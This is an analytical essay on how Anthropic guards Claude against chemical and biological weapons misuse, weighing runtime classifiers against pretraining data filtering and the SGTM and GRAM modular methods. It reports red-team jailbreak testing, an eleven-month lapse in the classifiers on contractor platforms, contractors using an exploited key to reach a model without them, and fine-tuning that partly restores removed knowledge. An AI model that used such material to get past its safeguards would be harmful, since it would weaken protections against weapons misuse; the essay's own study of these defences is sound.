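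To reduce the computation needed, the researchers added a probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that Claude produces anyway while it writes. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check that combines the probe with a separate classifier. Attackers can control the words of a request, but they would find it much harder to manipulate the internal signals. The probe also caught some exchanges that the separate classifier missed.

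Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system in 198,000 attempts, and Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability. The testers averaged about one attempt every 31 seconds, so many of the attempts were probably single messages rather than separate, carefully planned attacks. The result is still impressive, but one in 198,000 is not a determined attacker's chance of success, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness and can then use it repeatedly.

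The definition of a universal jailbreak is also strict. In an earlier two-month test that Willison described, participants had ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten.

The first classifiers' 95% block rate and the 33% figure for filtering measure different things. The classifiers lower the chance that an attacker gets an answer, while filtering makes the answers worse. Some jailbreaks also make answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Anthropic found that some attacks cut the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. The questions have four options, so the worst case is an 86% loss of accuracy above chance by the formula that Chen and colleagues used. Other attacks did much less damage, and Anthropic expected attackers to find new ones that preserved more of the model's ability.

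A classifier's mistakes are also easier to tolerate than a filter's. If a classifier blocks a harmless question, one user sees a refusal. Removing a harmless document from the training data affects every user of the finished model, which may then give a wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing, as the medically filtered models did when asked about botulism.

The 0.05% refusal rate, one harmless query in 2,000, comes from a month of use of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of those queries presumably had nothing to do with chemistry or biology, so the average doesn't show how often scientists were refused. If 1% of harmless queries were about those subjects and they accounted for all the mistaken refusals, one in 20 of them would have been refused.

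### Cost, updating and theft

A filter uses computing power once, before training, while classifiers add about 1% to the cost of every exchange for as long as a model is in use. That favours filtering, but developers have to train models to find out whether a filter works, whereas they can test a new classifier on an existing model. A participant in the discussion of Wei's post estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, and that the cost grows in proportion to both numbers. A model ten times larger, trained on 20 times as much text, would cost about $4 million, and a comparison needs at least two models.

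The clearest advantage of classifiers is that they are easier to update. If an attacker finds a new way to disguise questions, Anthropic can add examples of it and retrain the classifier without changing Claude. Changing a filter means repeating pretraining, or at least a long further stage of it. In an account of a later method, Anthropic called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Anthropic can tighten or loosen safeguards that run alongside the model, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company loosened the biology safeguards on a public model that year.

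Checking requests and answers can also reveal who is trying to misuse a developer's models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which the company detected and disrupted misuse, including biological misuse. Filtering pretraining data does not reveal misuse, because a poor answer from the model does not alert anyone to the question.

Filtering has an advantage if someone steals the weights, because the stolen copy runs without Anthropic's classifiers. Protections trained into the model would not last long either. In earlier studies that EleutherAI reviewed, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid protections added to open models. How much this matters depends partly on how well Anthropic guards the weights. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment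 of the dangers from its own models, noted that this security was still at the ASL-3 level. Even with filtering, a thief could give the model the missing documents, and O'Brien's later doubts about models with public weights apply equally to stolen ones.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026 also revealed a weakness that tests of the classifiers could not have found. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 the blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reader's account of the report, also describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed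 earlier.

The classifiers had therefore been off on these platforms for about eight months when Wei wrote that they gave high levels of defence. A software setting meant only for internal use had stopped them from blocking anything. It had also stopped the system from recording what they flagged, so nobody could find the problem by looking through the alerts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less demanding of the two kinds of chemical and biological attacker it plans for. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. O'Brien's idea of a separate model for registered scientists would depend on the same kind of screening, so it could have the same weakness.

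Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse and a handful of conversations that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

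The review is more reassuring about obvious misuse than about disguised requests. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 looked at the human side of the conversations, and Anthropic's work on jailbreaks had shown that one side can look harmless on its own. Staff also read only what the model had flagged, so they would not have seen a request that it missed.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low, a change that Zvi and rud.is also record. Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems of this kind it didn't know about.

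In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks with no classifiers blocking biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took model weights or customer data.

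A filter would have stayed in place through both failures, because no setting or stolen key can give a model documents it never trained on. But if it had worked only as well as the one Chen and colleagues tested, the contractors would still have been talking to models that retained most of their hazardous knowledge.

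## Can one training run give the benefits of filtering?

O'Brien's plan was to give most users a general model and registered scientists a fuller one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a similar case, in which a vetted biosecurity laboratory needs a model that can discuss advanced virology, while other users get one that can't. Filtering makes this expensive because a filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so the developer would have to train two separate models. Anthropic considers the cost prohibitive for its largest models.

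Each sensitive subject can be kept in the training data or filtered out, so the number of possible models doubles with each one. Two subjects give four possible models, and four subjects give sixteen. At $4 million per training run, the online estimate for a mid-sized model, sixteen runs would cost $64 million.

O'Brien's version avoids most of this cost by splitting a single filtered model in two late in training. But the developer then has to run a separate model for each group of users, which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls inefficient when some of the models get little use. That paper comes from one of two projects involving Anthropic in which developers instead train a single model on everything but confine the sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the weights.

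### Reserving weights for one subject

In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme described selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. During training, the backward pass calculates for each weight a gradient, a number that determines how far and in which direction to adjust that weight. Normally any document can change any weight, so knowledge of biology spreads through the whole model.

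SGTM reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and neurons, which process each word separately. In the larger of their two experiments, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They then treated documents differently according to their labels:

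| Label | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently harmless | General weights only | General weights only |
| Uncertain or missing | All | All |

The model trains on some harmless documents without the reserved weights, so it learns to work without them. After training, the researchers set these weights to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

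### Learning from documents with the wrong label

The researchers tested whether SGTM could limit the damage from harmful documents that a classifier misses. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. They knew the language of each story, so they could leave a chosen share of the Spanish ones unlabelled.

Filtered models quickly got better at predicting Spanish when even a few Spanish stories slipped through, while SGTM models improved more slowly. SGTM also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished SGTM model was only about as good at English as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through training. But when the researchers compared the two at the same level of English, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish.

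They also measured how much the model learned from the unlabelled stories:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens

The SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, which were 20% of its Spanish data. It predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the largest model (64 million parameters) with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

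The researchers think labelled stories first make the reserved weights good at Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish text then mostly adjusts those same weights. To check this, they measured the gradients that unlabelled text produced and found that Spanish mainly affected the reserved weights.

The test was favourable to SGTM because the missing labels were random and Spanish is very different from English. A real classifier tends to miss the documents that least resemble its examples of harm, and those may also be the least likely to adjust the reserved weights. SGTM's advantage also depends on the classifier missing something, since filtering removed the language just as well when the classifier caught all the Spanish.

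### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

The second test used labels from a real classifier, including any mistaken ones. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using the topic labels that Wikipedia's own classification service gives to articles. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

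The results are given as a compute penalty. A 95% penalty on biology means that the model predicts biology articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute.

| Subject | Narrow filter | Broad filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they trained on more general articles in place of the removed ones. SGTM removed more biology than either filter. It kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter, but less than the narrow one. The 99% figure is slightly extrapolated, because the smallest model the researchers used to estimate the penalties had about 2% of the largest one's compute.

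They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with Li and colleagues' unlearning method needed 13 million tokens of biology text to reach that point, the narrowly filtered model needed 85 million, and the broadly filtered and SGTM models needed 92 million each. The SGTM model may have needed more partly because it was weaker in general, so the researchers repeated the test against filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge. The SGTM model then needed about as much biology text as the narrowly filtered one.

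The model also has to be good at biology with the reserved weights in place, because that is the version a vetted laboratory would use. Its biology penalty in that version was 85%. A likely reason is that biology articles could change only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, which left little room to learn a whole science. The researchers tried reserving 256 neurons and letting biology text change some of the shared weights. This lowered the penalty to 30% before removal, but it also left more biology in the version for everyone else, which had a penalty of 88% after removal, compared with 95% for the narrow filter.

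### How GRAM trains its modules

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that AE Studio developed with Anthropic, is meant to produce both versions. Roland and colleagues published it in July 2026. GRAM keeps the ordinary weights, called the core, at full size and adds a small group of neurons to each layer for every sensitive category. Each category's added neurons form a module. In the main experiment, each layer had 6,400 core neurons and 640 neurons for each of the four modules.

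Suppose the next batch of training text comes from a collection of virology papers. Training then works like this:

1. The core and the virology module predict the text together, with the other three modules switched off.
2. The backward pass calculates how to improve the prediction.
3. The virology module always changes. The core changes only some of the time and stays frozen otherwise.
4. When the next batch is general text, the core always changes. Occasionally a randomly chosen module is switched on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

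Anthropic's summary describes a simpler version in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the experiments, the core also learned from 30% of the sensitive batches of children's stories and 50% of the sensitive batches from real dual-use subjects.

After training, the output of each layer is a sum:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

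Here x is the signal entering the layer, and each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Each m can also take a value between 0 and 1. As the researchers raised one module's m, the model got steadily better at that module's subject while its general performance stayed the same.

Roland and colleagues scored each model with a compute ratio, the share of an unfiltered model's training needed to predict a given kind of text as well as the scored model did. A model with a ratio of 1 predicts that text as well as the finished unfiltered model, and a model with a ratio of 0.5 predicts it as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through training.

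The researchers did not freeze the core every time because freezing it more often removes more of the unwanted knowledge but makes the model worse at that subject when its module is on. In the story experiment, always freezing the core gave a ratio of 0.88 on topics they wanted to keep and 0.69 on topics they wanted to remove, compared with 1.04 and 0.89 when they never froze it.

### Children's stories

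The first experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers made modules for four of them: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained one GRAM model with 26 million parameters and compared it with five filtered models. One filtered model was trained on only the other 44 topics, and each of the remaining four was trained on those 44 plus one of the module topics.

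With all the modules removed, GRAM scored 0.61 on deadlines and 0.69 on aliens, compared with 0.64 and 0.69 for the filtered model. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the GRAM model wrote about a small alien in the yard when it had its alien module, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it didn't.

The topic "bygone eras" was much harder to remove. GRAM scored 0.90 on it without the module, and so did the filtered model, which had seen no stories on that topic. Both models had apparently learned most of what they needed from the other 44 topics.

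### Four dual-use subjects

In the second experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code, contributed about 40 million tokens each. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA starts from a filtered model and adds small sets of weights that learn the missing subjects one at a time. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

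The table gives compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one with no special subjects and four with one special subject each. The figures come from AE Studio's version of the post by Roland and colleagues.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
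| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed subjects almost as thoroughly as filtering with a fifth of the training compute, and it did better on the subjects it kept. The researchers suggest that learning from all four subjects helped, whereas a filtered model learned from only one. GRAM also trained on the dual-use text three or four times as often as its share of the data would imply, which may account for some of the difference.

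Scores varied widely among the removed subjects that make up the average. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. If those scores were similar in the other configurations, the overall average implies that virology scored about 0.69 when removed. That would mean a model without its virology module still predicted virology papers about as well as the unfiltered model did two-thirds of the way through training.

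Filtering did little better, so the weakness is not specific to GRAM. The general data included educational web pages, which probably cover a good deal about viruses. Much of any paper is also ordinary scientific English, which the models could learn from other text. In the example sentences the researchers examined, removing a module mainly hurt predictions of specialist terms, such as "latency" in a sentence about a herpes virus. A ratio of 0.69 is therefore compatible with a large loss of specialist facts, but a test that scores every word can't measure that loss.

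For the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, going over them up to 200 times and keeping the best result. MaxEnt lost most of its effect, while the other methods held up. The GRAM models regained somewhat more of the removed knowledge than the filtered models did. The attack was small compared with EleutherAI's, which used 305 million tokens, nearly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues call their attacker limited and expect that more text or compute would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

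### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the third experiment, the researchers trained GRAM models at seven sizes, increasing the training data along with the number of parameters. They compared each with a filtered model that had seen general text and virology but not the other three subjects. The scores below are averages for those three subjects.

| Parameters | Filtering, removed | GRAM, removed | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
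|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Fine-tuning more than restored the missing ability in the smallest model but barely helped in the largest. Some of the larger models' greater resistance comes from the design of the test, since the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every size. That was about a fifth of what the smallest unfiltered model was trained on for each subject, but only about 0.2% of what the largest was trained on.

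Roland and colleagues note that their larger models were still better than their smaller ones at the removed subjects. As with the medical filters, a widening gap does not mean less knowledge in absolute terms.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored an unusual 1.51 on virology, the subject the models kept, after scoring about 0.94 to 1.02 at smaller sizes. In the smaller models, general text had been diluting the modules' training, so the researchers compensated by using the dual-use text more often. They fixed the dilution for the largest model but did not reduce the extra training. They expect a properly adjusted model to score close to the filtered one, which reached 1.01. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so they could not measure chance variation in those results.

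### Combining modules and missing labels

LoRA performed about as well as GRAM in most of these tests, so the case for GRAM's more complicated training depends on two further experiments. In one, the researchers switched on all four modules together, a combination GRAM had never trained with. GRAM's virology score fell from 0.99 to 0.95 and its general score from 0.96 to 0.90. With all of LoRA's added weights active, its scores fell further, from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text. It is therefore plausible that all sixteen of GRAM's configurations work, but the researchers reported results for only six: no modules, each module alone, and all four.

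In the other experiment, the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. The filter and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module active. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. After fine-tuning, its score rose to 0.76, so its advantage shrank but remained. This agrees with the Spanish experiment and has the same weakness, because the researchers removed the labels at random. They leave less random labelling errors as a question for future work.

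### Switching off, deleting and deriving

GRAM offers less protection against theft than filtering if the developer stores all the modules together, because a thief who copied the whole model would also get the virology module. The software setting that chooses which modules run could also be wrong. An incorrect setting disabled Anthropic's classifiers on its feedback platforms for eleven months. Running a copy with the modules deleted would avoid both problems for general users, but the developer would again have to run two versions.

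Deletion is simpler when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can remove the modules before release. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

Neither SGTM nor GRAM stops a user from supplying the missing text in a prompt. In an online discussion of the post by Roland and colleagues, someone asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. Another person replied with Rathi and Radford's point about monitoring, and added that making the model process millions of tokens about virology would take more compute than using knowledge it already had.

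The experiments also used models well below commercial scale. The largest had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not tested GRAM in the kind of training it uses for its products. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They measured only how well models predict the next token, and the SGTM models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. These results therefore cannot be compared directly with the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported.

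Like filtering, these methods may fail where dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. A general model that learns cell biology and genetics well may need little more to be good at virology. But if the developer moves those subjects into the virology module, ordinary users lose access to them.

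## Were the Claude models on sale trained on filtered data?

Anthropic's public documents do not settle whether the company filtered weapons-related text out of the pretraining data of the Claude models it sells. They bear on whether Anthropic used such a filter, whether the filter was strong enough to matter, and whether Anthropic counts on it as a safeguard.

A company could remove the few thousand documents that most plainly describe weapons, find that its model did about as well on tests without them, and rely on its classifiers to stop misuse. Outsiders could hardly tell this company from one that had never filtered anything, because both would publish the same list of safeguards and similar test scores.

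### The documents of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a *System Card* (2025), a long report on how it had trained and tested them. One short passage covers the training data, which included public web pages as of March 2025, material from other companies and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic also wrote that it had used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification".

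The passage does not mention weapons. Deduplication means deleting repeated copies of the same text, and developers classify documents for many reasons, such as recognising languages or discarding spam. The phrase would fit the pretraining filter that Chen and colleagues described three months later, which was a classifier, but it would be equally accurate if Anthropic had sorted documents only by quality.

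Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its models and safety practices, once had an entry on the same two models that listed the same data sources and did not mention filtering. The system card shows that Anthropic did filter the data in some way, so the fact that one document does not mention a practice is weak evidence that the company does not follow it.

Two other reports from May 2025 describe the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4, and neither lists a pretraining filter. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers protection against misuse by customers. It lists the four layers Anthropic had planned, from access controls to quick repairs, plus monitoring of forums and black markets by outside firms and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) has a similar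 list and adds the measures against theft. The only training data either report describes as filtered is the data customers supply when they fine-tune a model through Anthropic's products.

Before publishing its safeguards report, Anthropic removed proprietary details and anything that might help an attacker. A description of a pretraining filter could fall into either category, so the lack of such a description is better evidence that Anthropic did not rely on a filter than that it did not use one.

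Anthropic's arguments about theft are stronger evidence about whether it relied on filtering. The company considered what would happen if someone stole a model's weights and ran a copy without the classifiers. It judged this unlikely because of its security measures, but warned that a thief would gain the lasting, unrestricted access that its threat model treats as most dangerous. It did not argue that the stolen model would know too little to be useful, although a company that trusted a filter would have had good reason to mention it.

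The safeguards report also describes a trial in which Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific degrees but no experience in biology into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, one also had a model without safeguards, and one had a safeguarded model and a known jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, which scored about the same. Anthropic did not name the model, but its pretraining had left it able to help novices considerably.

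### Why Opus 4 received ASL-3 protection

The ASL-3 decision is weaker evidence that any filter had failed than it may seem, because Anthropic made part of it in advance. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, the company decided to apply stricter protections to its next frontier model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready early and start improving them. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic was still studying whether the model needed them and wrote that it might go back to ASL-2.

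Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests to show that a model falls below a threshold for dangerous abilities, and "rule-in" tests to show that it has crossed one. The company ruled out the ASL-3 threshold for Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2, but could not rule it out for Opus 4. The table gives the main biological results from the system card.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
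|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet alone | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Virology task 1 | Not given | 0.55 | 0.83 | Rule-out below 0.5, rule-in above 0.8 |
| Virology task 2 | Not given | 0.635 | 0.720 | Rule-out below 0.5, rule-in above 0.8 |
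| Creative biology | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | None |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Every participant made at least one critical mistake. The ratio was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the company considered it too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

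Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic described the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons as mixed overall.

In its announcement, however, Anthropic gave continued improvements in CBRN-related knowledge as one reason for the new protections. Ho and Berg quoted this passage in their review of such tests. The stated reason is some evidence against a strong filter, but it does not rule one out, because a model can gain knowledge despite filtering. The models that Rathi and Radford trained on text with medical content filtered out still improved at medicine as model size increased.

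### Could test scores reveal a filter?

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of their filter by comparing the filtered model with one trained on unfiltered data. Anthropic has not published such a comparison for any model it sells, and nobody outside the company has the data to make one. Outsiders can only compare Opus 4 with other finished models, which differ from it in many ways besides any filtering.

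The 33 weapons-knowledge questions look like the most direct test. Deloitte staff wrote them, and in the summer of 2024 Anthropic collected answers from novices, people with a degree in the field and experts with doctorates. Outside specialists graded the models' answers against a rubric for each question. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, while Sonnet 3.7 and an older model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each beat them on 18. Opus 4 is a stronger model than either overall, so its lack of improvement on these questions could mean that it was trained on filtered data.

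The numbers are too small to support that reading. If a model has an even chance of beating the experts on each question, its score typically varies by about three questions through luck, and the gap between two independent scores varies by about four. A filter that cut the score by a third, from 18 to 12, would therefore produce a gap only one and a half times the typical variation. Human graders add more variation, and Anthropic considered the test unreliable for that reason.

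Even a perfectly precise score of 17 would not show whether Anthropic filtered Opus 4's training data. If Opus 4 would have beaten the experts on 24 questions after training on unfiltered data, a score of 17 would reflect a strong filter. But if the other 16 questions concern details that rarely appear in public text, Opus 4 would have scored 17 with or without a filter.

Anthropic also gave its models search and research tools for the knowledge tests. The score therefore reflects what a model can find as well as what it learned in pretraining, so a filter could greatly reduce what the model remembers while barely changing its score.

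The planning trial had the same complication, since participants could use Claude's research tools and everyone had the internet. It also rewarded different abilities, because someone writing a long plan needs help finding sources, ordering steps and noticing gaps. A model can do all of this well without remembering much about weapons, so Opus 4 could more than double people's scores whether or not Anthropic had filtered its data.

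The uplift figure of 2.5 is also imprecise. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points for both the 25% and the 63% without explaining what it measures. The ratio's standard error is about 0.5 if the margin is the standard deviation among participants in groups of nine, or about 1.4 if it is the standard error of each average.

A model trained with a narrow filter should improve at general biology but not at weapons. Opus 4's results partly fit this pattern. It reached or exceeded the human level on three of four tests of laboratory skills that Anthropic ran without search tools, while its score on the weapons questions stayed flat. But the same pattern would appear without a filter, because governments and laboratories keep much weapons knowledge out of the public text that models learn from. If the pattern were one and a half times as likely with a filter as without one, someone who thought a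 filter was 50% likely would raise that estimate only to 60%.

Other results suggest that Anthropic did not use a very broad filter. The company found that models could sometimes score well on tests of analysing and engineering pathogens by searching the literature or using knowledge from pretraining. If recall accounts for any of those scores, some pathogen research evidently stayed in the training data. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, also reported that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on the Virology Capabilities Test within a year. That would be surprising if the company had removed most virology from the training data. The improvement is weak evidence for or against a filter aimed only at weapons, because the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information.

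Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on that test than the older Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4 did slightly better. Anthropic gave a single description of the training data for both new models, so the difference between them more likely comes from something other than data filtering.

Comparing models from different companies is no more reliable. On WMDP's chemistry questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy above chance was 27% lower than that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is close to the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues measured. The match is probably a coincidence. The two models were trained on different data, Claude ran without extended thinking, and refusing a question about a toxic chemical earns no credit, even if the model could have answered it correctly.

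The system card gives no scores for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic relied on government institutes in Britain and the United States for chemical testing and did not run its own. The American nuclear security agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks, and the results are secret. Anthropic also mentioned some mitigations for chemical risks without naming them. At launch its blocking classifiers covered only biological weapons, so it probably meant something else. Refusal training seems most likely, though filtering the training data would also fit.

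### From the published experiments to the forum claim

Chen and colleagues published their experiments three months after Opus 4 went on sale, and they made no claim about the models that customers use. They built their filter with models from 2024, so they could have done the work before or after Anthropic pretrained Opus 4.

If the company had adopted the method afterwards, a later system card might have mentioned it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) describes a model trained on public web data up to May 2025. The card repeats the phrase about deduplication and classification, and the surrounding passage does not mention weapons. This is mild evidence against a change in practice, but the phrase is general enough that Anthropic could have added a weapons filter without rewriting it.

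Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 and concluded, with less certainty than it wanted, that the model did not reach the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, although the resulting plans still contained errors that made them unworkable. If Anthropic did filter the model's training data, the filter did not prevent this improvement.

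Jerry Wei's January 2026 post on why Anthropic preferred Constitutional Classifiers to filtering is the clearest statement from an employee. It is good evidence that the company did not rely on filtering, but weaker evidence that no released model was trained on filtered data, because Wei did not say whether Anthropic had tried filtering only in research or also in a product.

The claim about a product came from a commenter on his post, who wrote that Anthropic had filtered some of Opus 4's data to bring the model below the ASL-3 threshold, but that this did not conclusively work. The commenter said Anthropic then considered filtering for more capable models and found that it would need to remove too much biology and chemistry.

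The second part closely follows what Wei had written, so the commenter could have taken it from him. The first part goes further, since Wei did not mention Opus 4 or an attempt to get a particular model under the threshold. The commenter does not explain how they could know this, so the claim remains unverified.

The claim is consistent with Anthropic's account, since the company had written that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. But that statement was public in May 2025, so the agreement adds little support. The company's early decision to prepare stricter protections is also consistent with the claim, because Anthropic could have filtered the data in the hope of avoiding ASL-3 and prepared the safeguards in case filtering was not enough.

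If the claim is true, Anthropic filtered Opus 4's training data, but the filter was too weak for its purpose. This would fit Wei's remark that narrow filtering had relatively small effects. The public record is equally consistent with the claim being false.

### The models of 2026

When Anthropic described GRAM in July 2026, it wrote that no production model used the method and that it was not sure any ever would. It did not say the same about filtering, which it called earlier work. In the same post, it wrote that its existing safeguards, refusal training and classifiers, do not change the knowledge stored in a model. This suggests that Anthropic does not rely on filtering as a safeguard, but it was a general remark in a research summary and did not describe how the company prepared the data for each Claude model.

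The description of training data was still almost the same in the autumn. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) wrote on October 2 that it had used deduplication and classification on the training data for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The entries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also mention "automated filters", but these are runtime classifiers that detect and block attempts to get help with weapons while a model is in use, not filters on pretraining data.

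By then Anthropic had replaced its old thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic treats all three models as having reached CB-1. Even for Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, the company did not argue that missing knowledge made the stronger safeguards unnecessary.

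This suggests that any filter behind these models is either weak or too uncertain for Anthropic to trust. However, the company treats a model as CB-1 when it prefers to be cautious. It ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, without the trials and expert reviews it uses for its most advanced models. On four tests related to the threshold, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, and below Claude Opus 5. A filtered model could also get such scores, for the same reasons as Opus 4.

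According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company kept the model below the CB-2 threshold because it had several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1, another of the company's most advanced models, below it. These weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts. Missing weapons documents could cause weaknesses like these, but so could poor judgment on long research tasks.

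Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader biological safeguards than Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It explained that these also limit access to research abilities that could be used for good or harm. So in 2026 the company was willing to withhold some useful biology from ordinary users, the drawback that had put Wei off broad filtering. Because it applied the safeguards to a finished model, it could restrict each product to a different degree and exempt approved researchers.

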